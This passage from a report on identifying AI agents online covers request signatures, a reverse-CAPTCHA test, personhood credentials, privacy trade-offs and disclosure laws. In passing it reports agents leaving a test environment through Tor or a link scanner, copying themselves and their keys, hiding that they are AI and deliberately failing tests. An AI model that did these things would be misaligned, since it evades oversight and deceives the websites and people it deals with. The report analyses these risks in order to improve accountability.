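Copying can also defeat identity checks. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that people can copy a model's files or an access key any number of times, and no cryptographic check can tell the copies apart. If an agent copied itself and its signing key to another machine, its requests would still pass the check, and websites would attribute them to an operator who no longer controlled the agent.

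Signatures could still have shortened some of the investigations of 2026. If OpenAI had signed all traffic leaving its test environment, DseWiki's owner might have learned in May whose agents were editing the wiki, as long as the old software kept the signatures. But agents that find another way out can send requests without a signature. The UK institute's agent used Tor, and Tencent's agents used a link scanner's browser, so the requests Amap received came from the scanner. The draft allows a remote browser to pass on an agent's signature and add its own, but the agent and the browser both have to cooperate.

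A missing signature is even less informative. Meunier and Major write that a website that receives no signature "has learned nothing about the sender", who may be a person, a script or an agent. *Web Bot Auth*, specification.website's guide for site owners, warns that blocking all unsigned traffic would lock out most ordinary browsers.

### Which agents identify themselves?

Web Bot Auth is not yet a finished standard. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, had planned to submit the protocol's specifications for approval in April 2026, according to the IETF's *WG Action* notice. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that the group did not adopt the current draft until 1 September.

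Some large companies have already started using identity checks for their agents. Google's *Changelog* shows that the company added an identifier called Google-Agent to its documentation in March 2026 and instructions for checking signatures in May. However, according to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, the company signs only some of this agent's requests and advises websites to keep checking IP addresses. An unsigned request labelled Google-Agent may therefore be genuine.

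Adoption among websites is harder to measure. *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, by Jesus and Morrison, describes a Cloudflare scan of the 200,000 most visited domains, filtered to those that agents might plausibly use. The scan found a robots.txt file on 78% of sites, but found two newer standards for agents on fewer than 15 sites combined. It also looks for Web Bot Auth key directories, but the post doesn't report how many it found. That number would count sites that send out signed bots and miss those that only check signatures.

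*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the best survey of the agents themselves, documents 30 deployed agents. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that they disclose by default that they are AI. Six used browser names like Chrome's together with home or local IP addresses, which makes them look like human visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

The Index appeared in February, before Google published its instructions, so more agents probably sign now. Some of the 21 may disclose without their developers having documented it. The figures count products, not visits, so they don't show how much agent traffic is undeclared. They probably overstate the share of all agents that identify themselves, because the Index can include only publicly known agents and would miss somebody's private harness.

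Developers also have a commercial reason not to sign. According to the Index, Browser Use is marketed as able to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human", and a signature would defeat that purpose. Wang and colleagues therefore consider voluntary schemes ineffective against agents that don't identify themselves. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* foresees a two-tier web, where identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. That would give honest operators a reason to sign, but it would also give other operators more reason to pass their agents off as people.

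### A test that language models pass

A script can use a signed identity, so *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes checking whether a language model takes part in an interaction at all. The paper addresses services built for agents, which scripts could flood with junk at almost no cost. The proposed test is a reverse CAPTCHA, meant to be easy for a language model and hard for a simple program.

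The service creates each question by inserting randomly chosen names and facts into a long story template. It can calculate the right answer from those facts, but the visitor receives only the finished text. Here is a much shorter, invented example: "Mara's crate weighs 12 kilos. Joss packed one 3 kilos heavier, then took out 5. Whose is lighter?" The texts in the experiment were 591 to 1,090 words long.

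Xu and Li gave the same 100 questions to eight language models and two scripts. The models answered 772 of 800 correctly (96.5%), with individual scores from 85% to 100%. A script that looked for words near the question's keywords got 21% right, and one that used fixed sentence patterns got 4%. The models' median answering times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. An answer used an average of 1,647 tokens, the pieces of text by which providers usually charge.

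With unlimited attempts, the script that scored 21% would get in after about five tries, at about three thousandths of a second each. A service could instead require three correct answers in a row. If success on each question is independent, the script would then pass about 1% of the time, a model with the average score 90%, and the weakest model 61%. Xu and Li suggest discarding questions that simple scripts can solve. They also warn that the templates must stay secret and change regularly, because somebody who collected enough questions could write a better script.

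Passing the test shows that a model probably answered the question, but it shows little about what happens next. Xu and Li acknowledge that a client could use a model for the test and a script for everything after it. A person could also paste the question into a chatbot. The test can't expose an agent that poses as a person, because the agent has no reason to take it and can answer incorrectly on purpose if it does.

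Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents without a test, using 720 visits to an experimental shop by people, scripts and agents. Their four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy. The study resembles the fingerprinting experiments and has similar limits. The human visits used for testing came from only four people, and the same tools appeared in training and testing.

They would combine all this evidence into a score from 0 to 100. A visitor would get 100 for either passing the test or having a verified signature. The signature rule undermines the purpose of the test, because a script with a valid signature would get the top score without using a model.

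### Proving that a visitor is human

The alternative is to give the credential to people, as Adler, Hitzig and colleagues describe in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government office or a company, checks once that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. The issuer could use an identity document, an in-person visit or a body scan. The person then keeps the credential on a phone.

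When a website asks for a credential, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows it holds a valid one without revealing whose it is. The phone also produces a pseudonym that stays the same on that website but differs on every other site. The website can therefore limit each person to one account, but neither the website nor the issuer can track that person across the internet.

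Identity checks would help the search for agents mainly by limiting how many accounts each person can hold. With one account per owner, Moltbook could have registered only about 17,000 agents, not 1.5 million. The Israeli company that ran thousands of fake accounts would have needed thousands of people willing to lend it their credentials.

Reddit has moved towards a weaker form of human verification. In May 2025, after the Zurich experiment, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said Reddit would use outside services to confirm that users were human but did not want to know their names. In March 2026 the company announced checks for accounts that show signs of automation, along with labels for automated accounts that follow its rules. It did not plan to check most users.

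One method is a passkey, a login key stored on a device, which the owner usually unlocks with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. Unlocking it is good evidence that somebody was at the device at that moment, but it doesn't show that the person has only one account or writes the posts. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most people the trouble, but the check then depends on detectors to flag the right accounts. If they flag 60% of agent-run accounts, the other 40% are never checked.

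### Agents with a person's credentials

A verified person can hand an account to software. The operator of the matplotlib agent, for example, could have passed any test of being human, then connected the agent to GitHub and stopped paying attention. The agent would have been just as unsupervised. Requiring a new proof before every post would make handing over an account more tedious, but the owner could still approve each request without reading the post.

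A website that used both kinds of credential would see the following.

| Visitor | Signed request | Proof of personhood |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that declares itself | Yes | No |
| Agent that hides | No | No |
| Person who has no credential | No | No |
| Agent on a verified person's account | No | Yes |

A website can't distinguish a hidden agent from a person without a credential, and it would mistake an agent with a borrowed credential for a person. The more people have credentials, the more strongly a missing one suggests an agent. Suppose a site has 100,000 visitors, of whom 1,000 are hidden agents without credentials. If 90% of the people have credentials, 9,900 people and 1,000 agents lack them, so only about 9% of the visitors without credentials are agents. If 99% of the people have credentials, the share is about half. But if half the agents also borrow credentials, the share drops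 to about a third, and 500 agents pass as verified people.

### Privacy and anonymity

Personhood credentials would be useful in this way only if almost everyone had one, and the objections to them are strongest in that case. People use pseudonyms to write about illness, violent partners or their government, and many would not trust a system that begins with a passport or an eye scan. Supporters reply that zero-knowledge proofs keep the website from learning who is posting and the issuer from learning where they post. If the software works as designed, this addresses the fear of tracking, but the issuer would still control who gets a credential, and a government could deny one to its critics.

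Having several independent issuers would reduce that power, but someone could then collect a credential from each. With five issuers, a limit of one account per person could become a limit of five. A website can offer people without documents or a suitable phone another way in, such as a staff review, but operators of agents will try that route too.

Identifying agents can also reduce their users' privacy. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that each request declare the agent's identity, the user it represents and its intent. This would make agents more accountable, but it would give websites more information about the user than an ordinary browser does. Meunier and Major instead advise that a key represent a company or a role, because websites could use a personal key to track someone.

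Small operators may worry more about being shut out than about being tracked. Cloudflare's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* explains that the company manually approves the services on its list of "verified" bots, so a hobbyist may depend on Cloudflare's decision. The IETF has asked its working group to consider the burden on bots and websites and the effect on the openness of the web. The group's July 2026 agenda also included a proposal for anonymous bot authentication (IETF, 2026). Anonymous credentials could let a website limit how often an agent visits without learning who runs it, so they would leave attribution unresolved.

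### Duties to disclose

The law already requires some disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form, although a later amendment gave providers of systems already on the market extra time. A California law in force since 2019 prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

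These duties give companies with a reputation and assets in Europe or California a reason to declare their agents. They will do much less to expose an agent whose operator is already breaking the law, because a regulator can't punish the operator for failing to declare the agent until someone finds it.

One of the European rules does depend on supervision. Anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. An unlabelled article may therefore have been written by a person, written by AI and checked by an editor, or published unlawfully by an unsupervised agent, and readers can't tell which.
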